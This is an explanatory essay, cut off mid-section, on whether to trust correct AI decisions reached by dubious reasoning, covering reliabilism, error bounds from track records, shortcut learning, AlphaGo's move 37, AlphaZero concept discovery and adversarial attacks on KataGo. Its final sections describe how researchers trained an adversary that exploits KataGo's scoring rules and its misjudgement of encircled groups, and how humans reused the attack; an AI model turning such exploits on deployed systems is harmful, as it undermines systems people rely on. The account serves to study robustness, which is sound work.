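# Should we accept correct AI decisions reached through reasoning people would reject?

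## What it means to reject the reasoning behind a correct decision

AI systems make or advise on decisions in medicine, lending, law and mathematics, and people mostly judge them by whether those decisions turn out right. But a decision can turn out right even when the reasoning behind it was bad. Suppose a water utility uses a program to choose which buried pipes to dig up. The program picks a pipe under Mill Street, and the crew finds a crack in it. An engineer later finds that the program did not use the pipe's age, its material or the water pressure. It picked the pipe because the inspection report carried the initials of an inspector, R.K., whom the utility happens to send to its oldest districts.

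Digging up Mill Street was a correct decision in the sense that it met the standard of success for its task, as a won game, a true diagnosis or a valid theorem does. Few engineers would endorse the reasoning behind it. Whether the utility should keep using the program anyway depends partly on what kind of fault the engineer has found, and people who object to a machine's reasoning often have different faults in mind.

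### Four different complaints

Sometimes people object because they can't see or understand the reasoning. A vendor may keep it as a trade secret, or the person affected may lack the training to read it. The sociologist Jenna Burrell called the second case opacity as "technical illiteracy", a label that *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) takes up. In both cases the reasoning is opaque only to some people, and disclosing it or having an expert read it for them solves the problem.

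Disclosing the reasoning doesn't help when it is too long or complex for anyone to follow. The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced the term "epistemic opacity" for this problem in his writing about computer simulations. *Grounds for trust* (2019), by Durán and Formanek, reworks his definition so that a process is opaque to a person who can neither access nor survey all the steps of its justification. According to *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), a large simulation has more relevant steps than a human can follow. Machine learning adds another difficulty because the system sets part of its own program from data, possibly without anyone knowing which part. Opaque reasoning can still be sound. For example, multiplying two ten-thousand-digit numbers is sound, even though no one could follow the calculation by eye.

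A third complaint is that the decision breaks experts' rules of thumb. If pipe crews believe that pipes in clay soil fail first, they will find it strange when the program keeps finding cracks in sandy soil. But a rule of thumb summarizes what has worked before, and a run of correct decisions that break it is evidence against it. Strangeness alone is a weak reason to refuse a result, and experts who study a strange decision sometimes adopt it.

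Informed people may also refuse to endorse reasoning even after seeing all of it. They may judge it invalid because a step does not follow from the ones before, or irrelevant, like R.K.'s initials. They may also judge it impermissible. For example, the program might have read residents' private messages and picked the streets where people complained about weak showers. That evidence is relevant and might predict leaks very well, but the utility has no right to use it. People object to invalid or irrelevant reasoning largely because they expect it to go wrong eventually, but no gain in accuracy would answer the objection to reading private messages.

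The complaints overlap in practice. Until the engineer looked, nobody at the utility knew whether the program's reasoning was sound but hard to read, or whether they would reject it as soon as they saw it. People worry about opaque reasoning, whether hidden or too long to follow, in large part because it may contain steps they would reject.

### How anyone knows the decision was correct

The Mill Street crew could see the crack. People can check some decisions this way immediately, however the decisions were reached. If a program offers two factors of a very large number, anyone can multiply them to see whether they give that number. If they do, the answer is right even though the method may have been absurd, and people can check the next answer the same way.

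Other decisions can only be confirmed later. A biopsy settles a diagnosis after a week, or a borrower repays a loan over five years. Until then somebody has to act on trust, but people do eventually find the errors and build up a record of how often the decisions were correct.

An individual decision is hardest to accept when no one can ever confirm that it was correct. A parole board that keeps a man in prison does not find out whether he would have committed another crime if released. All confidence in the decision then has to come from confidence in the process, so anyone who rejects the process can rely only on figures about other people. Those figures are also incomplete, because the board learns about reoffending only among the prisoners it released.

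Figures about other people can seem like the wrong kind of evidence. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, uses a well-known puzzle about a bus crash in a city where one company, Blue Bus, runs 80% of the buses. Blaming Blue Bus would be right four times out of five, but the 80% figure does not seem enough to punish the company, because it has no bearing on this particular crash. Eyewitnesses are also right only some of the time, but if the bus had belonged to another firm, a decent witness would probably have reported something else, while Blue Bus would still have run 80% of the buses.

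### Is a reliable process enough?

Philosophers have argued over a general version of this question for almost fifty years. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) proposed reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified when a reliable process caused it, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. He reached this view by comparing ways of forming beliefs. Perception, memory and good reasoning seem to justify beliefs and mostly produce true ones, whereas wishful thinking, hunches, confused reasoning and hasty generalisation seem to leave beliefs unjustified and often produce false ones. The process need not be perfect, and Goldman deliberately left the required rate of true beliefs vague because the everyday idea of justification is also vague.

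Reliabilism does not require believers to be able to state their justification, or even to know that they have one. Someone who learned a fact from excellent evidence and has forgotten the evidence may still believe it justifiably. This favours users of opaque machines, but reliabilism does not justify every belief that happens to be true. Goldman describes a character, Nelson, who believes a complicated mathematical truth because of "utterly confused reasoning". The belief is a theorem, so it could not have been false, but Nelson's way of reaching it would generally produce errors and so does not justify it. A single correct answer therefore counts for very little towards justification, both in Goldman's theory and in common sense.

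The best-known objection came a year later from Laurence BonJour, in *Externalist Theories of Empirical Knowledge* (1980). BonJour imagined Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence for or against his having it. One day Norman comes to believe that the President is in New York City. A reliable process produced the belief, so under reliabilism it appears to be justified. BonJour considers it plainly irrational because, from Norman's perspective, it has no apparent basis. Hauptli (2013), in *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour’s Structure of Empirical Knowledge*, describes a test that BonJour added in a later book. In this test, Norman also believes, on ordinary evidence, that the Attorney General is in Chicago. If he had to bet on one of the two beliefs, it would be rational to bet on the one about the Attorney General.

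Goldman's 1979 paper already contained a clause for some cases of this type. Under this clause, a belief loses its justification if the person has another reliable way of thinking available that would have led them to give it up. This covers the case of a man called Jones, whose trustworthy parents tell him, falsely, that his memories of being seven are inventions. Jones goes on believing the memories, which are accurate, but he is wrong to do so because he is ignoring good evidence. BonJour objected that the clause does not cover Norman, who has no such evidence to ignore.

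The reply that has since drawn the most attention is Goldman's later "approved list" theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes. On this theory, people notice which ways of forming beliefs tend to work, keep a mental list of good and bad ones, and consult it when they judge a new case. Clairvoyance looks like extrasensory perception, which most people list as bad, so they call Norman unjustified even after hearing that his power never fails. The theory explains the intuition but is less helpful for judging whether it is right, since lists can be out of date and a new kind of machine won't be on anyone's list. *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) found several reliabilist replies unsuccessful and proposed that a doubt about the belief's source, of the kind a properly working mental monitor would raise, undercuts the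 belief.

For decisions by machines, though, the dispute over Norman matters less than it seems to, because the utility, unlike Norman, can count how often the program was right. BonJour granted that an outside observer who knew about Norman's power could use him as an instrument, like a thermometer. Goldman, from the other side, remarked in a note that if people learned by experience that even wishful thinking was reliable, and relied on it for that reason, their beliefs would be justified. So both camps let a person with good evidence of reliability accept results from a very odd source, but they disagree about the believer who has no such evidence.

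The remaining question is about evidence, and Jones is a better model for it than Norman. Once the engineer has learned about R.K.'s initials, the utility has evidence about whether the program will keep working, and it would repeat Jones's mistake if it carried on as if nobody had found that evidence.

Philosophers who apply reliabilism to computers tend to require more than a record of correct outputs. Durán (2025) argues in *Beyond transparency* that an algorithm's output is justified if the algorithm is reliable, and that people can establish its reliability without seeing inside it. The evidence should come from several sources, including technical tests, established scientific practice and scrutiny by a community of experts. Durán's cautionary example is a program that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals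 and non-criminals by facial features. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 1 is perfect. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, about the level expected by chance, which suggested that it had found some real pattern in the original photographs. Durán holds that the program's verdicts are unjustified however accurate it is, because facial traits alone give no grounds for calling someone a criminal.

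That verdict is easy to agree with but hard to reconcile with a theory that counts an algorithm as reliable if it is right most of the time. If the program were right about 95% of the time on new faces from anywhere, a strict reliabilist would have to accept its results or object on other grounds, perhaps moral ones. Durán doubts, in a footnote, that the accuracy would hold up on a larger and more varied set of photographs, and the verdict seems to rest mostly on that doubt.

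Vandenburgh goes further, arguing that even a reliable system may fail to provide knowledge, and compares this to a person who reads 8:14 off a stopped clock when the time happens to be 8:14. The person has good reason for the belief, but it is true only by luck. It lacks what philosophers call safety, because it could easily have been wrong. In Vandenburgh's view, a medical model that relies on some accident of how patients sit for their X-rays could have the same defect, even if it scores well. The Mill Street decision could have it too. If R.K. had been off sick that week and a colleague had signed the report, the program might have missed the same crack.

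### What a track record proves

A system's track record, its measured rate of correct decisions on past or test cases, is good evidence within limits that a short calculation makes clear. Suppose testers try a program on $n$ independent cases and it makes no errors. Call its true error rate $p$. The chance of getting through one case without an error is $1-p$, and the chance of getting through all of them is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest error rate that still fits the result tolerably well, set that chance at 5% and solve:

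$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small $p$ the logarithm of $1-p$ is close to $-p$. For 1,000 cases without an error, the 95% upper bound is 0.3%, which means that if the true error rate were any higher, an error-free run that long would occur less than one time in twenty. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test cannot show that.

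The rule comes from medicine, where drug-safety specialists apply it to side effects that never appeared in a trial, and people who test AI systems now use it too. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies it to tests in which evaluators try to provoke harmful answers from a model. No harmful answer in 520 attempts puts the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers at 0.57%, and none in 2,100 puts it at 0.14%. But a model that gives a harmful answer once in every thousand attempts would still get a perfect score on a test of 313 attempts 73% of the time. Tighter bounds require many more trials. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists 29, 299 and 2,995 trials without a failure as the requirements for bounds of 10%, 1% and 0.1%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) uses the bound to decide whether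 to accept a system. Whoever owns the process sets a tolerable error rate in advance, and the system may work unattended only if the upper bound is within that limit.

The formula does not depend on how a program reasons. A thousand clean cases give the same 0.3% for a program that weighs age, material and pressure as for one that reads initials. But the formula holds only if the cases are independent and future cases arise in the same way as the test cases. A thousand pipes that one contractor laid along one road in one summer are not independent, so they should count as closer to one case than to a thousand.

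A high score can also be easy to get. In an example of Vandenburgh's, 2% of patients have a disease. A model that hardly ever reports it will be right about 98% of the time but give doctors almost no information.

The words "in the same way" raise an old difficulty for reliabilism, which Goldman noticed in 1979 and which later became known as the generality problem. The process that produces a belief belongs to many types at once, and each type has its own success rate. The Mill Street decision is one of the program's decisions, one of its decisions on reports that R.K. signed, and one of its decisions from the years when R.K. worked the old districts. The utility has to decide which type's rate to use. The track record gives the rate for the mixture of cases it covers, and the utility has to judge whether next year's cases belong to that mixture.

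### A test that favours the worse rule

Suppose the utility has two programs. One follows the rule the engineers intended, based on age, material and pressure, and is right in 95% of all cases. The other relies on initials, which are a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the right answer in the test data but has no stable connection to it. The engineers test both programs on 1,000 old reports about pipes that crews have since dug up. The shortcut makes 20 errors and the intended rule makes 50, so anyone judging by results alone would pick the shortcut.

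Then the utility begins to rotate its inspectors through every district. Iron still corrodes the same way, so the intended rule is still right 95% of the time. R.K.'s initials now predict very little, and the shortcut's accuracy drops to 60%. In the next 1,000 cases, the shortcut makes 400 errors and the intended rule makes 50. This is a distribution shift, a change between the cases on which people tested a system and the cases it later handles. If only a share $s$ of future cases come from the new arrangement, the shortcut's overall accuracy is $0.98 - 0.38s$, which falls below the intended rule's 95% once $s$ passes about 8%.

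More testing on old reports would not have revealed the problem. The shortcut is the better rule for those reports, so ten thousand of them would have given even stronger evidence for it than one thousand did. But anyone who examined the reasoning and knew that inspectors change districts could have predicted that the shortcut would stop working. Even someone who cares only about results therefore has a reason to care about the grounds for a decision.

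A reliabilist can reasonably answer that the program should be tested on cases from somewhere else. Reports from a town where R.K. never worked would have exposed the shortcut without anyone inspecting the program. Durán's version of the theory supports this test, because it defines reliability by how a system would perform over an appropriate range of cases and not only by its past score. In practice, though, testers can choose the right town only if they already have some idea of what the program might be relying on, and a large body of data contains too many possible accidental patterns to test one by one.

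### Explanation and justification

After the crack came to light, the utility could have defended the dig by pointing out that the main was ninety years old, made of cast iron, and under a bus route. If true, these reasons would justify the decision, meaning they would show it to be acceptable. They would still be false as an explanation, because none of them influenced the program's decision. A faithful explanation, one that matches what actually produced the decision, would cite the initials, which don't justify the dig. The same gap occurs in people, who often sincerely give reasons that had little to do with their choices. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) traces the concern with opacity to the human practice of explaining and justifying decisions, and observes that we currently want the people who use a system to be able to account for what they decided with its help.

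*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) separates epistemic justification, which concerns whether a model's output is reliable, from moral justification, which concerns matters such as fairness and legitimacy. It makes developers and the authorities that use the models responsible for showing reliability, since ordinary people affected by the decisions cannot reasonably be expected to do the statistics. It also treats reliability as nearly a precondition of fairness, because a model that errs at random will treat people unfairly almost by default. But a model can be reliable without being morally justified. The residents would still have a complaint about a program that reads private messages to find leaks, even if it passed every accuracy test the utility set.

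## AlphaGo's move 37 and what chess grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Experts sometimes reject a machine's decision because it breaks their rules, and later conclude that the rules were wrong. The best-known example comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. In March 2016 Lee Sedol of South Korea, the winner of 18 world titles, played five games in Seoul against AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI company DeepMind. AlphaGo won 4–1, and people still argue about the 37th move of the second game.

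Lee had a white stone on the fourth line from the right edge of the board, and AlphaGo, playing Black, put a stone diagonally next to it on the fifth line. Go players call this a shoulder hit. It is routine against a stone on the third line, because it presses the opponent towards the edge, where there is little territory to take. Against a stone on the fourth line, it lets the opponent take much more territory, and teachers had long held that uncertain strength in the centre was not worth giving that up.

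Conn (2016), in *The Human Dethroning Continues*, reported on the day of the game that many commentators suspected AlphaGo had made errors. DeepMind's co-founder Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls that professionals at first thought move 37 was a mistake, but that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win. Lee resigned after 211 moves.

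AlphaGo's win is weak evidence that move 37 was good, since the program made over a hundred moves in that game and might have won without this one. Lee's reaction is stronger evidence, because he had good reason to look for a flaw. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page quotes him as saying that he had thought AlphaGo was merely a machine that calculated probabilities, but that this move changed his mind and the program was surely creative.

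### How AlphaGo chose the move

AlphaGo combined a search through possible continuations with two neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting a great many internal values. One, the policy network, gives each legal move in a position a probability. According to Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Just Mastered Go, But One Game Still Gives AI Trouble*, DeepMind trained AlphaGo on 30 million moves by skilled players until it predicted the next human move 57% of the time, against a previous record of 44%. It then improved by playing against itself.

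The often-repeated figure of 1 in 10,000 for move 37 comes from this training on human games. After the game, David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, checked the program's calculations and found that this was its estimate of the chance that a human would play the move. Google's own account of the match describes the figure correctly, but many others are less precise. Even the Google DeepMind page gives the move a 1 in 10,000 chance "of being used", without mentioning humans. Such wording can easily lead to the mistaken story that AlphaGo saw a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning and gambled on it. AlphaGo would never have played a move with those odds, because it looks for the moves most likely to win.

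The figure measures how strange the move was. About 325 points on the board were still empty, so a random choice among them would have been about thirty times as likely to land on this one as an expert's choice was, by AlphaGo's estimate. But a policy network gives tiny probabilities to much of the board, and most of those moves are terrible. The figure is not evidence that the move was good or bad.

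AlphaGo's other network, the value network, estimates who will win from a given position. Hassabis explained to Discover that the policy network reduces how many moves the program has to consider on each turn, and the value network reduces how far ahead it has to search.

The search that uses them, called Monte Carlo tree search, repeats one routine thousands of times. The program starts from the position on the board and follows promising moves until it reaches a position it has not examined. It scores that position with the value network (in 2016 it also played a quick sample game to the end), then goes back along the path and updates the average score of every move on it. When its time is up, it plays the move it has tried most often. At each fork along the way, it follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

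$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}$$

where $Q(a)$ is the move's average score so far, $P(a)$ is its probability from the policy network, $N$ is the number of tries made from this position, $n(a)$ is how many of them went to this move, and $c$ is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that look plausible or have had little attention.

Suppose an obvious move has a probability of 0.4 and a strange one has 0.0001. Let $c$ be 5, and let both moves have a score of 0, meaning an even game. The program tries only the obvious move at first, which shrinks that move's bonus while the strange move's bonus slowly grows. After about 4,000 tries the two bonuses meet, at roughly 0.03, and the program tries the strange move. If the positions that follow score badly, the program goes back to trying the obvious move. If they score well, it tries the strange move more and more often and may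 end up playing it. So a low probability delays when the program examines a move but doesn't rule the move out.

It seems fair to call this reasoning, at least in part. Go players also read ahead ("if I go here, she goes there"), and a person can check any one of AlphaGo's lines on a board. But the scores at the ends of the lines come from the value network without reasons, rather like a master's feeling that a position is good, and nobody could survey all the lines. The reasoning as a whole is therefore opaque, even though each line can be checked. The commentators in Seoul saw none of it when they rejected the move, and they assumed that whatever reasoning lay behind it was wrong.

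### Lee's move 78

Three days later, in the fourth game, Lee played a strange move of his own. IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025) describes how he used move 78 to wedge a white stone between two black ones. Google gives this move the same 1 in 10,000 chance of being played as move 37. AlphaGo played badly after it, and Lee won. Silver cancelled the team's sightseeing for the next day so they could look for a bug, but they didn't find one.

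Spectators who had learned from game two to trust AlphaGo's odd moves would have been misled in game four, where its odd moves after Lee's wedge were poor. One way to tell whether a strange decision reflects knowledge or is a mistake is to see whether people can learn from it.

### Looking for new ideas in AlphaZero

AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone, by playing against itself, and beat the best chess programs of its time. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) set out to find ideas in AlphaZero that human players lack and teach them to grandmasters.

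The researchers began with positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. Those positions probably depend on something AlphaZero learned late in training. For each position, they ran the search and collected the line of play it chose, along with inferior lines it examined and rejected. They ignored pairs of lines that scored about the same, because the choice between them may have been arbitrary.

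Each position in a line produces a long list of numbers inside AlphaZero's network, 16,384 of them in one of the layers that the researchers studied. They defined a concept as a list of weights $v$ of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. They then looked for weights that score the chosen line at least as high as the inferior one at every step $t$:

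$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v\cdot z_t^{+} \;\ge\; v\cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for all } t$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the network's numbers at step $t$ of the chosen line and the inferior line, and $\lVert v\rVert_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Keeping that sum small pushes most of the weights to zero, which makes the vector sparse and leaves out whatever the concept does not need. Setting all the weights to zero would satisfy every condition as written, so a working version has to require that the inequalities hold by some margin. When a plan's purpose is to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

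This produces many candidate concepts, some of them familiar ideas and some quirks of a single position. The researchers therefore tested whether each concept could be taught to another AI. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on fewer than 20% of a concept's positions. They trained it on some examples of the concept and tested it on others. Students trained this way improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Keeping only the teachable concepts removed 97.6% of the candidates.

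To test for novelty, the researchers checked whether they could rebuild each concept more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 candidates after both filters. "Novel" here means only that the concept fits AlphaZero's games better than a sample of human games, as AlphaZero's own network represents both. A player may well have had the idea before.

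### Two positions

In one example, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened black king. Most players would continue the attack with Rxh5, capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead plays Qc1, retreating the queen to White's first row to regroup on the other side of the board. According to Schut and colleagues, this is the only plan that keeps White's advantage, even though it looks timid because it takes pressure off the king and is slow enough for Black to prepare for it.

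The grounds are easier to see in a puzzle that one grandmaster got wrong. The grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, then retreated it to e3 when a black pawn attacked it by advancing to h6. White ends up with the grandmaster's position, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7. The difference matters a few moves later, when White gives up the queen, which players count as nine points, for a bishop and a knight worth six together. White then stands better because the pawn's advance has exposed Black's king, but would be lost if the pawn were still on h7.

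The sacrifice breaks a rule that beginners learn, and the grandmaster had an ordinary reason for playing the usual move. But a strong player can follow the whole idea once somebody points out the pawn.

### What the grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred continuations, with no label or explanation for the concepts. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers randomly divided the puzzles between the first and last rounds and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

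| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two. On the concept behind the bishop puzzle, one grandmaster went from zero to two correct answers out of four, and called an idea in another puzzle for that concept useful but "not natural".

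The paper describes no control group, so nobody knows how much the players would have improved without AlphaZero's lines, or with lines that illustrated some other concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the examples may have primed the players to look for counterintuitive moves. A player who had learned only that the obvious answer was usually wrong might also have scored better. They reply that players at this level look for hidden ideas all the time, which is plausible but doesn't settle the question. The test on the AI students included a comparison with random positions, and a similar one for the humans would have helped a great deal. The study had only four human players, and Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, which seems right.

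Even so, it is some evidence that part of what experts reject is knowledge they lack. Studies of chess networks are consistent with this. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found many human concepts in AlphaZero's network, although the program had never seen a human game, so grandmasters and AlphaZero have shared concepts to build on. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found that this overlap shrinks in the deeper layers of another network that plays at grandmaster level. The network's early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but the figure fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which drive its better play. Guessing at an evenly balanced yes-or-no question would score 50%.

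Teachability alone doesn't show that an idea is sound, though. The water utility's engineers could have learned in five minutes to dig wherever R.K. had signed the report, and they would then have scored better on old reports. Shortcuts like this are often easier to teach than good reasons. In the chess study, too, a grandmaster who had learned one of AlphaZero's mistakes would have earned a point for it. The lesson is worth learning because AlphaZero's results against other players show its strength, and anyone who doubts Qc1 can play the position out. Teaching gives people good reason to accept an idea they had rejected only when they can check it against something other than the teacher.

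### Ten years of copying the machine

Go professionals have been learning from programs since AlphaGo, and on average it seems to have helped. City University of Hong Kong's *Unleashing human potential* reports on research covering 71 years of Go, which found that human players improved after AlphaGo. MIT FutureTech's *Standing on the Shoulders of AI* summarizes an analysis of 69,974 professional games from 2003 to 2021. After programs clearly overtook people in 2017, professionals changed their first moves, their usual opening patterns and how they first invaded each quarter of the board. Their moves also became less varied.

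Professional Go players began copying AI moves before they understood them. Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017) described professionals trying AlphaGo's early corner invasions, although no one fully understood how they led to victory and the experiments were not yet producing consistent wins. In 2026, players still copy moves they can't explain. They train daily with KataGo, a powerful Go program, and the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, matches the AI's choice more than 37% of the time, according to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*. Fanatical Futurist's *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike* (2026) adds that competing professionally without AI is now practically impossible.

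Lee has mixed feelings. In *8 years later*, written for Google, Lee (2024) said that students can learn far more by studying games played by AI. But *Article* (smatovic, 2026), a chess forum thread, quotes him as later saying that he learned Go as an art, and "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art."

A more damaging complaint is that copying AI moves teaches players very little. A commenter on *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, claims that human play has improved only before move 60, while players can still follow memorised AI moves, and is no better in the later part of the game that usually decides it. Another commenter compares this to mathematics, where checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A Go program is worse than a textbook in this respect because it gives the answer without the proof, so a student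 can learn to recognise a good move and still be unable to find the next one.

If the claim about move 60 is right, professionals have mostly accepted the programs' decisions without gaining the knowledge behind them, and would probably do poorly on a test like the grandmasters' unseen puzzles. But openings recur from game to game and later positions hardly ever do, so the effects of study would appear mainly in the opening even if players understood what they had studied. Another commenter points out that before computers, when a master won with a new opening, others copied it, mostly without understanding it.

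How people use the programs probably matters as well. In an exchange on his website, the essayist Henrik Karlsson suggests that players mainly use AI analysis to find the moves where their chance of winning suddenly dropped. An experienced amateur replies that this describes beginners and casual players, and that strong players do more with it. Someone who follows the lines to see why a move failed can at least examine the reasons, as the grandmasters could.

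The gap between people and programs remains wide. In July 2026 Shin played KataGo in a match that Lantz's *Go Lives* describes as the first serious one of its kind after years of casual games. 강's *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026) reports that Shin lost the first game heavily and won the next two, the last by 11.5 points. He won the second by 4.5 points, but he began it with a two-stone handicap worth about 17 points, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He had five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop calculating during his turns.

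The same article describes how playing a program affects a professional's judgment. When KataGo starts a fight or leaves a weak group of stones undefended, its opponent feels almost certain that it has an answer ready, and so tends to avoid the fight. Professionals suspected a mistake when they saw a strange move in 2016, but now they suspect a trap. They accept the program's strange moves largely because of its track record, and this hurts their play whenever a move really is a mistake.

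### Why games are an easy case

Accepting decisions on trust is unusually safe in Go and chess because a game is over within hours and everyone agrees who won. AlphaGo also played hundreds of thousands of games against itself, and no hospital could practice that much on its patients. Training that rewarded only moves professionals approved in advance would have ruled out move 37. AlphaGo didn't need their approval because the result of each game would soon reveal bad ideas.

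Mistakes in Go also have minor consequences, as when AlphaGo lost game four to Lee Sedol. Lee had no right to an explanation of move 37, because a player who accepts the rules of Go accepts any legal move, however odd the reasoning behind it. Patients and prisoners have not agreed to accept decisions about them regardless of the reasoning used.

The rules also stay the same, so a Go program never faces quite the problem the water utility had when its inspectors changed districts. But they don't determine how opponents will play, and people have since beaten KataGo in even games with simple strategies that no professional would use.

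## How simple strategies beat a superhuman Go program

KataGo is a free Go program that the programmer David Wu released in 2019. It chooses moves much as AlphaGo did, and it learned by playing against itself. After the equivalent of 513 days of training on one graphics chip, it beat ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. By 2022 KataGo had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 such days, and professionals and amateurs around the world were using it to check their own games.

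KataGo's search is measured in visits, one for each pass through the search routine. Without any search, it plays its network's first choice, at about the level of a top-100 European player. At 4,096 visits per move, it is already much stronger than any human.

### Training an opponent for one program

In 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues set out to beat KataGo without building a stronger Go player. They trained a second program, the adversary, against a frozen copy of KataGo, the victim (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). In ordinary self-play both sides improve together, but here only the adversary learned, so it could specialise in exploiting KataGo's mistakes.

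The adversary's network started with random weights. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so the researchers had to be able to run that network on any position but never had to look inside it. A beginner would lose every game to KataGo and learn little, so they started the adversary against an early, weak version. They moved it to later versions as it began to win, and then let KataGo search more.

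The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Under the computer rules KataGo trained with, an area doesn't count as territory while enemy stones remain in it, even hopeless ones that human players would agree to remove. The adversary left such stones in KataGo's areas until KataGo passed, then passed too and won on points. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

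Because that trick could be dismissed as a quirk of the rules, the researchers barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. The trick then lost all 1,000 test games. Training again against this repaired version produced a different adversary that captured stones on the board. Its training took about 14% as much compute as KataGo's, and it won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. When KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move, the adversary won 1,007 of 1,052 games (95.7%).

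More searching helped KataGo, but it still lost most of the games. The adversary won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits per move and 72% of 50 games at ten million, a search that takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Fifty games is a small sample, so the adversary's true win rate at ten million visits could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

### What goes wrong in a ring

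In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A group is safe if it encloses two separate empty spaces, because the opponent can't fill both at once. Otherwise, it has to escape or capture some of the stones around it to survive.

The adversary first builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones join into a ring, which the adversary then surrounds from the outside, so the ring lies between two sets of the adversary's stones. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, KataGo has numerous chances to save the ring and takes none of them. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%. That estimate often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the whole ring, when the game is already lost.

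KataGo's network evidently misjudges whether a ring is safe. Wu suggested that it had learned to judge whether a group is alive by a local method that fails on larger groups. The network was convolutional, meaning that it combined information from neighbouring points, layer by layer. On a ring, such a method might come back to where it started and count the same empty points twice, as someone counting the doors of a round building might walk past the first door and keep counting.

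Wang and colleagues found some signs of where the error arises. They compared two positions that differed by a single stone, so that only one contained a complete ring. The network's internal representations of the two positions were fairly similar up to the 25th layer but differed sharply in a few places in the 26th. Later training on ring positions changed the network in the same places. These findings narrow down where the problem is but don't explain how the network evaluates a ring.

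### Why amateurs beat the program that beats KataGo

The adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, even though KataGo beats professionals and professionals beat amateurs. This relation is non-transitive, as in rock, paper, scissors. The researchers looked for this pattern on purpose. If they had only found a way to train a strong Go program with less compute, that program would also have beaten KataGo, but it wouldn't have lost to amateurs.

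This loop is a problem for anyone who judges a system by its rating, because ratings assume that a player who beats the top players should also beat everyone ranked below them. Earlier research had argued that such loops become less common in games like Go as players improve, which made finding one with a program as strong as KataGo unexpected.

One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, is a Go expert and learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. Pelrine played without computer help on a public Go server and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that other people ran. Pelrine even won after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap, with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. The attack is therefore an idea that people can understand and reuse. People have also used it by hand to beat other leading programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

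### Average-case and worst-case performance

KataGo's track record and its losses to the adversary measure different things. Let $w(o)$ be its chance of beating an opponent $o$, and $q(o)$ the share of its games that it plays against that opponent. Then

$$\text{average case} = \sum_o q(o)\,w(o), \qquad \text{worst case} = \min_o w(o)$$

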